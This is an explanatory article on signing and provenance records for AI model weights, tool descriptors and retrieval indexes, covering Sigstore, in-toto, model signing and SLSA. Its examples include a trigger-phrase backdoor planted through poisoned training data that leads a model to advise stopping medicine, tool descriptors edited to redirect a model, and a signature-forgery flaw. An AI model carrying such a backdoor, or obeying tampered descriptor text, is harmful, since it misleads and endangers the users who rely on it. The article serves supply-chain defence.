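# Provenance records for AI artifacts: what origin, build and input evidence can and cannot show

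## What a provenance record is and how it is checked

A provenance record is a signed statement about where a digital artifact came from, who or what made it, and what went into it. The practice comes from software distribution, where the people who install a package rarely know the people who built it. AI developers have started to apply it to the parts of AI systems.

Suppose an insurer finds that its customer assistant told a policyholder in the spring to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Another company trained the model, several suppliers provide the tools, and a script rebuilds the document store every night. The insurer needs to know which weights, tool descriptors and documents were used to produce that answer, and where each came from. The files on its servers today may well differ from those used in the spring, and a file name such as "model-final" doesn't show which version was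 used or where it came from.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds to its input. A single weights file is often tens of gigabytes, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), and comes with smaller files for configuration and for turning text into the units the model works on. Many companies download these files from a public hub. In an October 2023 post on AI supply chains, Google compared inspecting weights to reverse engineering a program in search of malware, and concluded that inspection cannot settle whether someone has planted bad behaviour in a model. The remaining evidence is the file's history.

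A tool descriptor is far smaller, often a few lines. It contains the name, description and parameter schema (the arguments the tool expects) that a model uses to determine what an external tool does and how to call it. The model reads the description as text, along with everything else in its context, so anyone who edits it can change what the model does without changing the tool's code.

A retrieval index is a searchable store of text passages, usually with embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning near one another. When a customer asks about a medicine, the system finds the closest passages in the index and gives them to the model. The insurer rebuilds the index every night, so it has had hundreds of indexes, and only one of them was used for the bad answer.

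Provenance records for weights, descriptors and indexes concern what went into the running system. They are separate from labels on AI-generated pictures, audio and video, which concern a model's output. The two do share some technology. *Sentry* (2025) cites Atlas, a framework for attesting machine-learning pipelines that borrows C2PA, a standard best known for its use in media labels.

### Digests, signatures and attestations

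A record must identify one exact artifact, and it does so with a digest, the short fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is a one-line tool descriptor or a forty-gigabyte weights file. Changing a single byte of the input changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. If the insurer's logs hold the digest of the weights that the server loaded in the spring, staff can look for records about exactly those bytes, even if someone has since renamed the file.

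Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a stored digest can show that a file has not changed since someone recorded the digest, but not whether it was the right file to begin with. Some party has to vouch for that.

A signer vouches for a message by running it and a private key through an algorithm that produces a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The check does not establish who the holder is. Moore (2021) observes in *Santa's signatures part 1* that anybody can sign a holiday card as Santa Claus. A verifier therefore has to know beforehand which signing identity (the person, organisation or automated workflow behind the signature) to expect.

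A bare signature over a file conveys very little information. Some public software package registries sign whatever their users upload, and Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a release uploaded by a thief with a stolen access token therefore gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. An attestation conveys more because in it a named party signs a claim about an artifact or a machine, such as "Our build service made this file from that source code." A provenance record is an attestation about an artifact's origin, the process that made it or the inputs to that process.

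### The layers of a record

The most widely used formats put the claim in a signed wrapper and package that wrapper with material for checking it.

At the centre is the in-toto statement. The name comes from a security project, in-toto (Latin for "as a whole"). in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a subject, which lists the artifacts by digest; a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim; and a predicate, which holds the claim itself. Real statements use JSON, a plain-text data format, with long addresses as type names. Here is an invented one for the insurer's model, laid out for reading and with the digests cut short:

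```
Type:             in-toto Statement, version 1
Subject:          name     claims-assistant/weights
                  sha256   9c41e0...d27b
Predicate type:   SLSA build provenance, version 1
Predicate:
  Builder:        Alder Models training service
  Code:           repository alder/claims-assistant, commit 5be20f...
  Parameters:     3 passes over the data
  Inputs:         base model   sha256   71aa3c...08fe
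                  dataset      sha256   e6025d...b914
```

The record amounts to the claim that Alder Models' training service made the file with this digest from this version of the code, this base model and this dataset. Each input has its own digest, so staff can look for records about the base model, and then about whatever went into that.

Under the specification, a verifier matches subjects by digest alone. The name in the example is optional and does not count towards a match, although a verifier's policy may use it. A statement may list several digests of the same file, computed with different hash functions, and one match is enough. A verifier that still accepts an old, broken hash function is therefore only as safe as that function, whatever other digests the statement lists. The specification leaves the producer and consumer to agree on which hash functions are acceptable.

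The predicate can hold nearly any claim, such as the results of a vulnerability scan, so many in-toto statements are attestations but not provenance records. The predicate in the example follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for describing how a build platform produced an artifact. An AI bill of materials is a structured inventory of the models, datasets, software and settings in a system, though people sometimes expect it to describe how an artifact was produced as well. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) distinguishes the two, noting that an inventory can name the model that someone used but does not record which session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it.

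Around the statement goes an envelope in a format with the name DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). It has a payload (here the statement), a label for the payload's type, and one or more signatures. Sigstore's *package dsse* gives the exact string that the signer signs, where SP is a space and LEN the length:

```
"DSSEv1" SP LEN(type) SP type SP LEN(payload) SP payload
```

The signature covers the type as well as the payload because an attacker could otherwise take a document signed as one type and present it to a program that reads it as another. SLSA's *Software attestations* calls for an authenticated message type to prevent this confusion. The two lengths stop anyone from shifting the boundary between type and payload.

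The outermost layer is the bundle, a single file that holds the envelope, the signer's certificate and, where there is one, the entry from a transparency log. A verifier can therefore check the envelope offline, as Tekton's *OCI Storage Encoding Format* notes. A producer who signs with an ordinary key includes the public key or a chain of certificates in the bundle.

### Signing with Sigstore

Ordinary keys are a nuisance. The signer has to keep the private key secret for years, get the public key to every user without anyone swapping it on the way, and have some plan for telling all of them if a thief gets hold of it. Sigstore, an open-source project with a free public signing service, ties signatures to accounts that people and automated workflows already have. Its documentation calls this "keyless" signing, which is a bit misleading, because there is a key and it just doesn't live long.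 Going by the steps in Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) and in the documentation of Sigstore itself, a signing run goes like this:

1. The signing program creates a new key pair in memory.
2. It obtains an identity token from a login provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The token follows OpenID Connect, a standard by which one service vouches to another for who has logged in. An automated workflow gets its token from the platform it runs on, without a human at the keyboard.
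3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof that it holds the private key. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the public key to the identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to the certificate-management vendor Evertrust.
4. The program signs the artifact or statement and then throws the private key away.
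5. It sends the artifact's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which adds an entry with a timestamp.
6. It saves the checking material for users, nowadays as a bundle.

The certificate expires long before anyone checks the signature. The signature can still be verified, because the verifier uses the timestamp in the log to check that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Short lifetimes also remove most of the need to revoke certificates, because a stolen key becomes useless within minutes.

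A transparency log is a public, append-only list of signing events. Rekor combines its entries into a tree of digests and signs the top digest at intervals, so any later change to an old entry would alter that digest and be detectable. The log cannot keep out false signatures. If someone takes over a developer's account, Fulcio may well issue the intruder a valid certificate, but the real owner can find a public record of it in the log. Sigstore's *Security model* makes users responsible for watching for certificates in their own names, and acknowledges that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor may go unnoticed if no third party monitors the logs. It also acknowledges that Rekor's operator could fake a timestamp much more easily over a short window than over a long one.

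### Verification

A signature is useful only if someone checks it. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* makes this point about the project's own work and adds that users must know the signer's identity in advance. The Python Software Foundation, for example, publishes a table that lists the release manager's email address and login provider for each signed Python release.

According to a Sigstore guide, a verifier should decide which Sigstore service, login provider and identity at that provider to expect for a bundle before running any command. The service matters because anyone can set up a copy, and a careless operator might issue certificates without properly checking tokens. The identity matters most in practice. In many cases anyone can open an account with the provider, so knowing only that some GitHub workflow signed the bundle is nearly worthless as evidence. For a GitHub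 workflow, the identity contains the organisation, repository, workflow file and branch.

The client program then verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate and confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that Rekor's log contains the entry, and that the signing happened within the certificate's lifetime. For this it needs Fulcio's and Rekor's own public keys, which it has to get through a separate channel because a server under an attacker's control could supply false keys. Sigstore distributes the keys with The Update Framework, an older system for secure software updates.

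The verifier next checks the identity. In the guide's worked example, a Java library called ristretto 2.0.0, the command accepts any GitHub workflow identity that begins with the address of the library's repository, and the check passes. This pattern is fairly loose, because any workflow on any branch of that repository would also pass. A stricter verifier would specify the release workflow and the main branch.

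The verifier also recomputes the digest of the file at hand and compares it with the subject. This check is easy to forget when the signature covers a statement, because the signature on a genuine statement about one file remains valid even if the statement is placed next to a different file. For example, a Red Hat post describes signing a small IBM language model, verifying it successfully, deleting its configuration file and verifying it again. The second verification failed, although the signature and the weights had not changed.

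Finally, the relying party applies its policy, the rules on which identities, processes, inputs and runtimes it accepts. SLSA's *Build* guidance treats this as a separate step, in which the verifier compares the contents of the provenance with its expectations after checking the signature and the subject. The insurer might accept weights only from Alder's training service, and only if the base model is on an approved list. Cryptography cannot supply these rules. The SLSA guidance also states that it does not yet cover attacks that trick someone into requesting the wrong package, such as one with a nearly identical name.

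Producers can write some of the rules themselves. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes the original in-toto design, in which the project's owner signs a layout that lists the production steps, who may perform each one, and which outputs must reappear unchanged as the next step's inputs. Whoever performs a step signs a record of what went in and what came out, and the user's software compares the records with the layout. Nesbitt applies this to the 2024 backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. The attacker, a trusted maintainer, hid most of the malicious code in the public repository as test files, but the modified build script that triggered it was only in the release archive. Verification would have failed if the layout had required the packaging step to start from exactly the files of the tagged source.

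A record that passes all these checks is good evidence of which artifact it describes, that nobody has altered the artifact, and how the signer says it was made. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) takes much the same view of such records and warns against automatically treating them as proof of safety or human authority. Whether to rely on the artifact depends on six premises, including who actually controlled the signing identity and whether the record is still current.

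### From software packages to models

Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in-toto in 2019 and estimated, after analyzing 30 past supply-chain compromises, that its deployments could address 83% to 100% of historical attacks. Google introduced SLSA in June 2021 in *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021), and five keyholders signed Sigstore's root of trust the same year. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2022) announced the general availability of Sigstore's public service in October 2022. That year, Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias described the system in *Sigstore* (2022) and gave the limited adoption of software signing as the reason for building it. In October 2023, Google proposed applying both Sigstore and SLSA to machine learning, arguing that a training run is a build and training data is a dependency, so the existing guidelines should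 mostly carry over. It admitted that describing datasets and pretrained models still needed work. Version 1.0 of the model-signing library came out in April 2025, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommended that every training pipeline sign its models by default, leaving provenance for the training itself as a future step. NVIDIA now signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still had to check those signatures by hand when they loaded a model.

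## Signed model weights: what follows from a valid signature

Alder Models, the insurer's fictional supplier, publishes its weights with a signature file, and an engineer at the insurer successfully verifies the signature. How much the insurer learns from this depends on what Alder signed, and it is usually less than the phrase "verified model" suggests.

### The model-signing format

A model arrives as a folder of weights files (called shards when the producer has split the weights) and smaller supporting files. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, recommends a single signature over the whole set. If Alder signed each file separately, users would have to collect and check a signature for every file, and an attacker could combine the configuration from one release with the weights from another, since both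 would have genuine signatures.

CoSAI's preferred format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its core as a list of all the files with a digest for each. This list is the manifest. An invented one for a model with three files could look like this:

```
config.json                    sha256   4b1f90...e3a2
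weights-1-of-2.safetensors     sha256   a07c3e...51d8
weights-2-of-2.safetensors     sha256   c9925b...7f06
```

The signing program puts the manifest into a canonical form, a single agreed way of ordering and writing the entries (here by file path). Without one, two programs could list the same three files in different orders and end up with different bytes to sign. The program can also compute a root digest, one value for the whole model. In a simple scheme it joins the file digests end to end, in canonical order, and hashes the result:

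```
root = SHA-256( 4b1f90...e3a2 || a07c3e...51d8 || c9925b...7f06 )
```

A change to any file changes the root digest. Other documents, such as a SLSA provenance record, can refer to the model by this single value. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a discussion on the project's issue tracker, ralphbean uses the root digest as the subject of every attestation that travels with a model.

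The program then places the manifest in an in-toto statement, signs it in a DSSE envelope and saves the bundle as a separate file. Signing doesn't change the model's files, so the method works for any file format. A producer can sign with Sigstore, a company certificate, a self-signed certificate or a bare key.

According to *rh model signing*, the documentation for Red Hat's version of the library, the library first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files on disk into a second manifest and compares the two.

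Suppose an attacker who controls a download mirror changes some numbers in the second shard. The signature on the manifest is still valid, because the attacker hasn't changed the manifest. But the altered shard hashes to, say, 18e6d4...90bc, where the manifest has c9925b...7f06, so verification fails. If the attacker writes the new digest into the manifest, the signature no longer matches. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own account. That signature is valid, and only the identity check catches it, because the certificate names the attacker's account instead of Alder's. The library has no default settings for verification, so the engineer has to specify whose signature to expect.

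An added file is a subtler problem. Suppose the attacker leaves the three files alone and adds a fourth, weights.pkl, to the folder. It is in pickle, an older Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. The three listed files still match their digests, so a verifier that checks only those files would pass the folder. A loading program that loads pickle files ahead of other formats would then open the attacker's file.

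By default, the library catches an added file because its second manifest covers the whole folder and so has an extra entry. But Sigstore's *Releases* page lists an option to ignore files that aren't in the signed manifest. This is convenient for someone who keeps logs or notes next to the model, but it removes the protection against added files. The library also skips Git's own files by default. An engineer who allows such exceptions should make sure the loading program cannot read anything the verifier skipped.

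### The cost of hashing a large model

OpenSSF recommends checking the signature each time someone uses the model, not only after the download. For an ordinary program, the check is too quick to notice. Verifying a model takes longer because, although the signature covers only a short manifest and is quick to check, the verifier also has to read and hash every byte of the weights.

Common hash functions such as SHA-256 process a file block by block, and each step needs the result of the one before. A computer therefore cannot spread a single file's hash over many processors, and hashing time grows in proportion to file size. Gan and Ghodsi, in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that occupied 8.6 gigabytes in their tests, took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning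 Models* (2025) puts the largest models at over a terabyte. At that 26-second rate, hashing one terabyte would take about 50 minutes. Hashing several files at once saves time, and for very large models CoSAI suggests hashing portions of a file separately.

Gan and Ghodsi's system moves hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), where the weights have to go anyway. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each block independently, and then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and thousands of GPU threads can work on its blocks at the same time.

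They compared GPU hashing with ordinary hashing on a 64-core CPU, using five models of which GPT2-XL was the largest. The version that was usually fastest reads each layer in place in GPU memory, and it was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The low figure is for SHA-256, which modern CPUs speed up with special instructions, and the high one is for SHA3 on GPT2-XL. This version needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler version first copied all the layers into one continuous block, so it needed room for a second copy of the whole model.

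These models are small by current standards, and the software runs only on NVIDIA hardware. A file's Merkle-tree digest differs from its plain digest, so the producer has to sign the tree digest before users can check the file this way. The GPU receives only the weights, so the configuration and other files in the folder still need an ordinary check.

### Three kinds of claim

By signing a model with OMS, a producer currently claims only that a set of files belong together and have the listed digests. CoSAI calls this an integrity claim and describes two other kinds that a producer can sign. A provenance claim states that a particular process made the model from particular inputs. A generic property claim states that the model has a particular property, such as a certain benchmark score. Each kind of claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

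How much a user has to trust A depends on the kind of claim. Any user can test an integrity claim by hashing the files. Testing a property claim may mean running the benchmark again, which is possible if the benchmark is public and the user has the hardware. Provenance claims are the hardest to test, because nobody outside Alder sees what goes into a training run and few could afford to repeat it. For most users, believing a provenance or property claim therefore depends on trusting A.

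Under what CoSAI calls the claimant model, users first decide which identities they trust, then check the signature, and then believe the claim. If a claim turns out to be false, they trust that identity less in future. This should work reasonably well between companies that deal with each other for years, but it does little for the first victim of a false claim, and nothing if the falsehood is never discovered.

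CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, and at the latest when they store it in a hub. If Alder signs only at publication, an insider can alter the weights after training, and the company can sign the altered version without knowing it. A second signature at publication is still useful because it shows that the model went through the company's release process. Anyone who retrains, fine-tunes or compresses the model has to sign the new version.

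Users should verify the signature right after downloading the model and again just before a program loads it into memory. CoSAI recommends checking the signer's identity against the organisation's policy first, then the files, and then any further claims. The policy can also have rules about things that nobody signed, such as a ban on pickle files. CoSAI says hubs should check uploads too. Sigstore proposes that hubs display the result on the model's page, where users can either trust the hub's result or repeat the check.

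### From a valid signature to reliance on the model

The insurer's engineer wants to get from "the signature is valid" to "we may rely on this model". That step needs six premises:

1. Control: the owner of the signing identity was in control of it at the time of signing.
2. Binding: the bytes that Alder signed are the bytes that the server loads.
3. Truth: the signed statement is true.
4. Completeness: the statement omits nothing that matters for this use.
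5. Sufficiency: what the statement describes meets the insurer's policy.
6. Currency: all of this still holds today.

The cryptographic checks give strong evidence for binding, some for control and hardly any for the other four premises. Even an engineer who was 95 percent sure of each premise, and treated them as independent, would be only about 74 percent sure that all six were true.

Nobody can tell from a valid signature who was using the signing account. IBM signs its Granite models as Granite.Preview@ibm.com, but a customer cannot know which people or programs can log in under that address. A thief's signature looks the same as the owner's. In the TanStack compromise, a hijacked build gave malicious packages valid provenance. Sigstore's short-lived keys and public log make a theft brief and visible if the owner watches the log, as Red Hat instructs signers to do in its documentation.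 A producer who signs with a bare key has neither protection, although the signature file has the same format.

Matching digests support binding only for the files that the developer signed, and many users never load those files. They run a quantized copy, a smaller version with less precise numbers that usually comes from someone else. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that no signature links such a copy to the original weights. The insurer can still satisfy the binding premise by asking for a signature on the exact file it loads, but that signature has to come from whoever made the file, which gives the insurer one more party to trust.

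A signature doesn't prove that a statement is true, but it offers some support because the signer can't easily disown the statement later. If the insurer reruns a benchmark and gets a much lower score than Alder claimed, it can hold the signed claim against Alder. This deters Alder from making false claims that customers can test, but it is a weaker deterrent against misdescribing training data, which customers can't easily check.

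No statement lists everything. Alder's record might name the main dataset but omit a short final round of training on customer chats, and every line of it would still be true. The insurer can make completeness a workable requirement by deciding beforehand what it needs to know (for example, every round of training and every dataset) and rejecting any record that lacks an item. A plain OMS signature would fail this test because it contains nothing about how Alder made the files.

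A buyer needs a written policy even when the supplier has a good reputation. CoSAI concedes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A true and complete record might describe a model that Alder tested only on general knowledge in English, and those tests would be no basis for letting it answer German policyholders' questions about medicines. Someone at the insurer has to decide which tests and scores count before anyone can compare a record with them.

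A valid signature does not show that a model is current. A signature from March still verifies in November, even if Alder found a fault in May and withdrew the model. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. That is fair for alteration, provided users check the signature, but the hub could still serve the withdrawn version with its valid signature. The insurer therefore needs an up-to-date list of releases from Alder itself.

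The cryptography behind a signature also becomes less secure over time. In a post excerpted in Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026), Trail of Bits warned that software may stay in use for 20 years while its signature becomes untrustworthy within 10. Sigstore originally allowed only one signature algorithm, using the P-256 elliptic curve, but Trail of Bits has since helped make the algorithm configurable.

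Zvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256 on 3 December 2026, but cautions that, as far as he understands, nobody has "cracked" anything. Chrome plans to show a full-page warning from 15 March 2027 for websites whose certificates depend on an authority with a P-256 key, according to Root.cz's *Chrome plánuje prestať dôverovať kľúčom P-256 certifikačných autorít*. The plan covers websites, not models, but the example key in Red Hat's model-signing instructions is also P-256, and producers with old models in circulation should expect to sign them again.

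### A backdoor, a swapped file and a flaw in Sigstore

Suppose someone at one of Alder's data suppliers slips poisoned examples into the training set. The finished model behaves normally until a customer's message contains a certain phrase, then advises the customer to stop taking their medicine. *Sentry* cites work by Gu and colleagues on networks with hidden triggers like this. Alder's pipeline signs the model as soon as training ends, as CoSAI advises.

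Control, binding and truth all hold here. The identity is Alder's, the bytes match, and the model has the digest that Alder claims. If Alder adds a provenance record, it will also be true but incomplete. It will include the dataset's digest but not the fact that the dataset is poisoned, because nobody at Alder knows that.

The signature is evidence that Alder intended to release this file, not that it intended to release the backdoor inside it. Two common descriptions of signing are therefore too strong. CoSAI writes that an integrity claim assures users that the model is the one the producer "intended to release", and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to develop the format, presents the problem as proving that a deployed model is exactly what its creator intended. A dishonest producer can also validly sign a file that it backdoored itself, as Liu and Tsai note of people who make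 quantized copies. The signature becomes useful once someone discovers the backdoor, because Alder can then publish the digest and every customer can check whether they are running that model.

Swapping a file after verification breaks a different premise, binding, and leaves the other five intact. The engineer verifies the folder at nine o'clock, and the server loads it at five past. In between, an intruder with write access to the disk replaces the second shard. The insurer's logs correctly record a successful verification of a genuine Alder model, but the server is running an altered one. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

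Verifying immediately before loading, as CoSAI advises, narrows the gap between verification and use but does not close it. To close it, a program has to hash the bytes after they reach memory and then run the model from those same bytes. Gan and Ghodsi's system, designed to address tampering on the user's own storage, does this on the GPU. It still relies on an uncompromised machine to run the check, though hardware measurements of the loaded weights can reduce that reliance. Insiders seem the most likely to swap weights in this gap. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance and argue that users should ideally verify artifacts before every use.

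The signature check worked properly in both of these cases. *No, not RSA-2048*, a 3 December 2026 post by Chainguard, which sells secured open-source software, describes a case where the check failed. An attacker who had stolen a single identity token could keep producing valid Sigstore signatures indefinitely. The flaw did not let attackers sign as someone else without such a token.

The flaw involved Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. An Ed25519 public key is a point A on an elliptic curve, and a signature on a message M consists of a point R and a number S. The verifier checks this equation, in which B is a fixed point that everyone uses:

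```
S·B = R + k·A       where k = hash(R, A, M)
```

The message affects the verification equation, S·B = R + k·A, only through k. Sigstore accepted the curve's neutral point as a public key A. This point behaves like zero in ordinary addition, so multiplying it by any number gives the same point, and adding it to another point changes nothing. The term k·A therefore drops out whatever the message is, leaving S·B = R. Anyone can pick a number S and compute the matching R, and those 64 bytes are then a valid signature on every message under that key. They also pass Fulcio's test of whether an applicant holds the private key.

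The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, but the attacker can keep using it after that. Sigstore accepts either a log entry or a timestamp under the RFC 3161 standard as evidence of the signing time. The timestamp covers the signature, not the artifact. Since the attacker's signature is always the same, one timestamp from those ten minutes works for every later artifact.

Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day. The public advisory is GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f. The model-signing library uses the Python version, so people who verify models have reason to update.

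Because of the flaw, the insurer cannot assume that Alder controlled what was signed in its name. Even if Alder had noticed the theft within the hour and locked the account, the thief could still have signed new models in Alder's name months later, with a timestamp from before the lock. The flaw also affects the argument's starting point, because "the signature is valid" only ever meant that a particular version of some software had accepted it. It is worth recording the version so that staff know which checks to repeat after a fix like this one.

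### Who signs and who checks

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), which announced the model-signing library, said that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face did not show whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had meant to train. NVIDIA had started signing its models in March 2025, a month before the library's launch. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since then has had an OMS signature.

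IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing uses. In its instructions, IBM also writes the signing address with capital letters in one place and without them in another, and a verifier that compares identities character by character would treat the two as different. Red Hat distributes its version of the library as a technology preview.

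There is much less evidence about checking. CoSAI's account of NVIDIA's programme has no figures on how many customers verify the signatures.

Liu and Tsai come closest to a hub-wide measurement, though they tested reproducibility rather than signatures. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format popular for quantized copies, and asked whether an outsider could rebuild the file byte for byte from the recorded inputs. Two repositories had no weights file to examine. For 148 of the other 198, an outsider could obtain the source materials, but none of the 198 passed because none recorded the environment used to make the copy, partly because GGUF has no field for it. Even if the original developers had signed all their weights, people who download these copies could not use the published records to confirm that the files came from those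 weights.

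## Build and training provenance: recording how an artifact was made

The insurer's engineer verified Alder's signature and learned which files belong to the model and which account signed them, but not how Alder made them. Build provenance supplies some of that missing information. SLSA defines it as an attestation that a particular build platform (the service that runs the steps producing an artifact) made certain artifacts by carrying out a described build. The platform usually writes and signs the record, which makes it the platform's account of a process it ran, whereas a bare signature is a company's endorsement of a finished file.

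The difference matters most when the publisher can't be trusted. SLSA lists a past attack involving The Great Suspender, a browser extension, in which an attacker published a version that wasn't built from its supposed source code. A publisher's signature would have been valid on that version too. Provenance from a build service would have identified the sources the service used, and users could have noticed that they were the wrong ones.

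### The fields of a SLSA record

SLSA calls a build platform's customer a tenant. At Alder, the tenant is the team that starts a training job, and the platform is a training service that another Alder team runs. The table lists the rules for Level 2 and above.

| Field | Content | Who supplies it | Required | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject | names and digests of the output files | platform or tenant | yes | must identify the output by digest |
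| buildType | the kind of build, which determines how to read the other fields | platform | yes | not applicable |
| externalParameters | settings that the tenant chose | tenant chooses, platform records | yes | at Level 3; below that, best effort |
| internalParameters | settings that the platform chose | platform or tenant | no | no |
| resolvedDependencies | files that the build fetched | platform or tenant | no | best effort at every level |
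| builder.id | the platform's identity | platform | yes | not applicable |
| invocationId | an identifier for this run | platform or tenant | no | not applicable |
| startedOn, finishedOn | start and end times | platform or tenant | no | not applicable |
| byproducts | logs and other side files | platform or tenant | no | no |

"Platform or tenant" appears so often because SLSA lets the tenant's own build steps supply the subject and any optional field, even at Level 3. The platform must generate the other required fields itself. A careful verifier therefore checks the platform's documentation, which should list the fields tenants can fill in, before relying on a field such as the start time.

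A tenant who supplies the subject could claim to have built someone else's file. This adds little to what a tenant can already do, because a build step can always download a finished file and output it unchanged. For weights, a "training job" might only run a download command, and every required field in its record could still be accurate. The engineer would have to read the job's code to find out.

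External parameters need the most checking because the tenant chooses them. Under SLSA, verifiers should treat them as untrusted, compare them with the expected values, and reject any they don't recognise. Internal parameters don't need this check because anyone who relies on the record already trusts the platform that sets them.

In SLSA's example, the repository and branch are external parameters, which are required, while the exact commit is a resolved dependency, which is optional. A branch such as "main" changes every time someone adds code, so the commit is needed to identify the code that ran. The insurer should reject any record without the commit, even though such a record can conform to the specification.

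The builder identity stands for everything a verifier has to trust in order to believe the record, including hardware and staff. Verifiers must accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. GitHub's signature, for example, is evidence about builds on GitHub Actions but not about builds on Google's service.

### What each Build Level makes hard

Under SLSA, people examine a few platforms thoroughly by hand, and the many artifacts from those platforms are then checked automatically. The Build Levels grade the platforms. The verifier keeps a table of builders and the highest level at which it trusts each one. In SLSA's example, one builder claims Level 3, but the verifier trusts it only to Level 2.

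At Level 1, the build process automatically produces a record, which may have no signature. SLSA calls such a record trivial to forge, but it makes mistakes harder, such as releasing software from a commit that isn't in the official repository. The insurer would have to trust everyone who could edit the weights or the record anywhere from the training machine to its own disk.

Level 2 requires a hosted platform that generates and signs the record. Someone who alters the weights on a download mirror can no longer produce a matching record, so the insurer doesn't have to trust the mirror, but it still has to trust the people who can start jobs. The platform must have some protection against tenants who tamper with provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. The level relies partly on deterrence, because tampering would take a deliberate attack that could get an employee fired.

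At Level 3, the platform must keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps, give each build a fresh environment and prevent builds from influencing one another, even within one project. Someone who stole an Alder engineer's password could still start a job with malicious settings, but the record would list those settings. Forging the record would require exploiting a vulnerability in the platform, which SLSA considers beyond most attackers. Isolation sometimes fails, as it did in the TanStack compromise.

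SLSA states that Level 3 doesn't cover a malicious insider among the people who run the platform. Since Alder runs its own training platform, the insurer gets protection from a rogue engineer on the model team but very little from Alder as a company. The insurer would get more protection if an outside firm ran the platform.

Level 3 also permits a build to send work to a remote service or a machine outside the platform's control, which could easily happen in training. Suppose Alder's hosted job only submits work to a GPU cluster elsewhere, waits two days and collects the weights. The platform can sign an accurate Level 3 record of that job, but the record would contain little about the machines that trained the model. SLSA's *Build Environment Track*, which deals with the build machines, is still a working draft.

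### Training claims and an admission gate

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes six kinds of claim about a training run. The producer signs these claims through Sigstore as in-toto attestations about the digest of the finished weights. Most of the claims fit naturally into SLSA's fields.

| Claim | What the producer records | Closest SLSA field |
|---|---|---|
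| Data | dataset names, versions or digests, sampling rules | resolvedDependencies |
| Code | training scripts, configuration, commits | externalParameters and resolvedDependencies |
| Environment | digest of the container image, library versions | resolvedDependencies |
| Hyperparameters | optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, random seeds | externalParameters |
| Hardware | type of accelerator, driver versions | internalParameters |
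| Run | times, checksum of the logs, output digests | times, byproducts and subject |

A container image is a packaged copy of the software a job runs in, and hyperparameters are the settings that control training. Buyers probably most want to know about the dataset, but under SLSA it goes in a field that the platform only has to complete on a best-effort basis. A company that adopts SLSA for training should itself require the platform to record every dataset.

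Tan and colleagues suggest recording the hyperparameters and hardware details only as hashes. This keeps Alder's recipe private, but the insurer learns nothing from the hashes until Alder discloses the settings. The insurer can then check the settings against the hashes.

Producers don't yet have one agreed place to record all this. In June 2025, OpenSSF said it still hoped to add more details to the model-signing format, including training data sources and hardware. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the group's media-label format to models and training sets.

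Tan and colleagues want organisations to enforce the claims at a "promotion gate", a program that decides whether an artifact may enter training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks the file format and blocks any that can run code on loading. It verifies any signatures and provenance the artifact has, and scans the accompanying packages and scripts for malware. An organisation can also feed in sandbox results, such as an unexpected network connection during a test load. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and writes an audit record.

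It also considers six release claims, which concern safe use: the artifact's identity, its format, any embedded code, scan results, a summary of evaluations, and the permissions the model needs. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is stored in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists possible remedies, such as converting the file to a safer format. If a sandbox test then reveals suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks the model.

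The work is a four-page position paper with no prototype or measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a compromised package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors, and to measure delay and the burden on human reviewers. They intend to report coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A gate that quarantined everything would score very well, so the false-positive rate on harmless models, which they also plan to measure, will matter at least as much.

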